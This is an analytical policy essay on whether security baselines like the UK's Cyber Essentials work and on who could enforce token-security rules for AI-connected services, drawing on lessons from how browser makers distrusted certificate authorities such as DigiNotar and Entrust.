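Cyber Essentials, a British certification scheme launched in 2014, provides some of the best-known evidence on whether a simple security baseline works. It covers firewalls, secure settings, user access, malicious software and security updates. For the basic certificate, an assessor reviews a company's answers to questions about itself. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing. None of the five areas specifically covers access tokens granted to other companies, so the scheme is better evidence on baselines in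 general than on the breaches at Drift or Vercel.

In 2024 a UK government minister said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim and that the government could "now prove" that the scheme improved security. An earlier comparison of organisations with the same insurance policy, based on claims in 2022, gave a figure of 80%.

Careful firms are probably more likely to get certified, and they would make fewer claims anyway. Suppose the certificate has no effect. Suppose also that careful firms make a claim in 1% of years and careless firms in 6%, and that 90% of certified firms are careful, compared with 20% of uncertified firms. Certified firms would then make claims in 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5% of years and uncertified firms in 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 6% = 5%, which is 70% fewer claims for certified firms even though the certificate had no effect.

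A 92% gap is harder to explain by selection alone. Even if every certified firm were careful and every other firm careless, the gap in this example would be 83%. To reach 92%, careless firms would have to make claims at least 12.5 times as often as careful ones. In an insurance study that Woods and Seymour reviewed, the security practice most strongly linked to fewer claims was associated with a 5.58-fold difference. Several good practices together could produce a larger gap, but the scheme probably does reduce claims, though probably by less than 92%.

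The British government's own evaluation cannot settle whether certification prevents attacks. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never had a certificate. It compared the groups' opinions and practices rather than the number of successful attacks, and did not match organisations in detail. Certification bodies passed the survey on to their own clients, while most of the other group answered by phone, and only 6% of the organisations contacted that way took part.

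In the survey, 82% of certificate holders were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But organisations without a certificate were similarly confident in their own security, which DSIT attributes partly to overconfidence. When asked about using the scheme to manage their suppliers' risks, 8% of certificate holders said they had noticed fewer incidents and 57% said it was too hard to judge.

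Laboratory evidence has different problems. One widely cited study randomly selected 200 known software flaws, found that 137 could affect at least one of four hypothetical companies, and calculated that the five controls would fully or partly address 98.5% of those 137 flaws. Woods and Seymour object that the study assumed companies would install updates promptly. The study also gave every flaw equal weight, whereas attackers exploit only about 5% of known flaws and choose the ones that work best.

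Woods and Seymour also reviewed 18 studies that linked security measures to real incidents. Reducing the number of systems exposed to attack and installing updates quickly performed best. A second sign-in step, such as a code from an app, cut takeovers of individual accounts by 99% in a Microsoft study. But in a study of whole organisations, it had the weakest link to insurance claims of the 11 measures tested. It may lose much of its value when a company applies it to only some accounts.

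They conclude that how a company carries out a measure matters more than whether it has the measure, and that rules demanding specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk. That may be too pessimistic about well-written rules. An assessor can test whether a cancelled token stops working within five minutes, whereas a rule to "have a process for cancelling tokens" invites a box-ticking answer. Few of the studies were designed to establish cause and effect, and none was a randomised trial, so the evidence for or against such rules is not strong.

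Better evidence could come from companies that had little choice about getting certified. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes a wealth manager that asked more than 2,800 partner firms to get certified and then had about 80% fewer incidents. This avoids part of the selection problem because careless partners had to join too, though other improvements over the same period could still explain some of the fall. A stronger study would compare the claims of firms that certified only to win a government contract with those of similar firms whose contracts did not require it.

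### Who adopts a voluntary standard

The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* contrasts the 92% claim with the scheme's low uptake. About 31,000 organisations held a certificate in early 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible. Roughly 31% of large British companies had one, compared with 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff.

Cost is one reason to keep a baseline short. According to the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure*, the scheme's designers considered many more controls but kept to five, partly because each extra one would make certification harder and more expensive. A baseline for connected AI services could also limit costs by putting the heaviest duties on companies that store many customers' tokens. Fernhill would mainly have to keep a list of its connections and grant narrow permissions.

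Buyers have done much to spread the scheme. Since 2014, the British government has required a certificate for contracts that involve personal data or certain technology services. In the DSIT survey, 35% of certificate holders said such contracts were their main reason for first getting one. Monthly certifications rose from 500 in January 2017 to more than 3,500 in February 2024.

However, only 15% of certificate holders required their own suppliers to get certified. If each company independently had a 15% chance of doing so, the requirement would pass through two links about 2% of the time. It would therefore rarely get from Fernhill through the connector company to the logging firm unless each contract required the supplier to pass it on.

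### How browser makers remove a certificate authority

A limited number of certificate authorities sign the certificates that browsers use to check whether a website is genuine. Each browser uses a list of the authorities it trusts. If a browser maker removes an authority from the list, the browser shows visitors a warning instead of the websites that use that authority's certificates.

In 2011, an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue at least 531 false certificates. Someone then used one of them, for Google's websites, to spy on people in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July but did not tell the browser makers, who learned of the false Google certificate in late August, after an Iranian user saw a warning in Chrome. They removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities within days, and it was bankrupt before the end of September.

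DigiNotar had passed its audits, but investigators from the security firm Fox-IT found outdated software, a weak administrator password and no antivirus protection on the servers they examined. Removing trust in DigiNotar's certificates also caused disruption, because the Dutch government used them for its own services. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands by a week at the government's request.

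Browser makers have since become willing to act against a certificate authority even when nobody has broken into its systems. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a large American authority, after it had broken rules for years and failed to improve as promised. Other browser makers followed. Certificates issued before a cut-off date in November kept working until they expired, so websites had months to find another supplier. Entrust sold its certificate business in early 2025.

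Several conditions made this possible. A handful of companies control nearly all browsers, and the browser checks the certificate whenever it makes a new secure connection. Website owners can switch authorities quickly, so removing one doesn't take its customers offline for long if they have notice. Authorities also record new certificates in public logs, where outsiders can spot ones that should not have been issued. Before those logs, browser makers had to rely much more on audits and on authorities reporting their own failures.

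Software can enforce some rules without an inspector. For example, browsers reject certificates valid for longer than a set limit, so any longer one that an authority issues will not work. For new certificates, the limit fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026.

### Who could play the browser's role for AI services?

No company has the same position among AI-enabled services, but several control a connection that other companies need.

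| Possible point of control | What it could check | How a service could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Text sent to the model, and whose account pays | Rent another model or run an open one |
| Platform that holds the data | Every request made with its tokens | Only by doing without that data |
| AI application | The tools its users connect | Reach users through another application |
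| MCP registry | What a tool's developer submits | Give users the tool's address directly |

Many services rely on model providers, which could require every business customer to meet a baseline and cancel the keys of those that did not. However, a provider that sees the text Fernhill sends to the model still cannot see how the connector company stores its tokens. A strict provider would also risk losing customers to a more lenient one.

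An MCP registry has even less power, since removing a tool from the list does not disconnect anyone already using it. AI applications have power closer to that of browsers. The maker of a popular assistant could refuse to connect it to any tool that failed a check, which would give the tool's developer a strong reason to comply. But Fernhill wrote its own assistant, so another company's rule would not apply to it.

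The platform that holds the data is probably the best point of control for stolen tokens. A platform such as Salesforce or Fernhill's database company issues the token, receives every request made with it and can refuse any of them. Google already requires many apps that request the most sensitive Gmail permissions to pass a yearly outside security assessment. Platforms can also enforce some requirements through their software, as browsers do with certificate lifetimes. If the database company accepted only short-lived tokens bound to a key, the connector would stop working unless it supported them, so no one would have to audit the connector company to check.

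Platforms could enforce only part of a common standard. A platform cannot tell from requests alone whether a supplier checks its software updates, or whether an agent keeps a courier's note away from its refund tool. There is also no public record of badly stored tokens comparable to the certificate logs. Rules on all three would still depend on audits like the ones DigiNotar passed. Each platform also protects only its own data, so every service whose tokens the Drift intruder held would have needed similar rules. Browser makers and certificate authorities agree on common rules through an industry forum, and the large data platforms could form one too.

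A forum like that would have considerable power over smaller companies. A platform that sells its own AI assistant could write security rules that exclude a rival's assistant, so it should have to publish its reasons and allow appeals. Browser makers discuss most cases against certificate authorities in public for a similar reason.

Common rules can also lead everyone to the same product. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Many security standards call for this kind of software, and a few suppliers dominate the market. A rule that requires a result, such as making stolen tokens useless, leaves room for several independent designs, while a rule that names one software package would create a new shared dependency. Under either rule, companies could still all choose the cheapest compliant supplier.

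### When countries have different rules

The companies in Fernhill's chain may be in four different countries. European law applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, and authorities can take a product off that market. A fine is much harder to collect from a company with no staff or assets there. The logging firm might have no European customers of its own, so its only link to Europe would be the connector company's contract.

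Rival rules add cost even when their requirements are similar. A large model provider can pay for separate assessments in Europe, Britain and the United States, but a small toolmaker may have to choose one market. Europe has this problem within its own laws, and the amendment to the AI Act requires the Commission to request standards that cover the Act and existing product laws together. A high-risk AI product that meets the main security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the cyber security part of Article 15 of the AI Act.

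Countries can recognise one another's certificates without passing identical laws. Singapore has agreements with Finland and Germany under which a security label issued for a smart device in one country counts in the other. Mutual recognition works best for narrow technical requirements that both sides can test. It would be harder for the American accord, because each company sets its own internal standards and a foreign regulator would have no common requirement to recognise.

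Some differences between countries are about national security, and technical agreement will not remove them. China requires makers of network products to report security flaws to the government within two days of learning of them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to tell European authorities within a day about flaws that attackers are already exploiting. A company that sells in both markets may have to tell both Chinese and European authorities about a flaw before it has a fix, and each side may worry about how the other will use the information.

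A platform's technical rule avoids some of these conflicts because it applies to every request, wherever it comes from. If Fernhill's database company rejects copied tokens, a thief who finds one at the logging firm can't use it, whatever the law in the logging firm's country. Governments can still interfere by ordering a platform to cut off foreign companies, or by asking it to delay a disconnection, as the Dutch government asked Microsoft to do in 2011.
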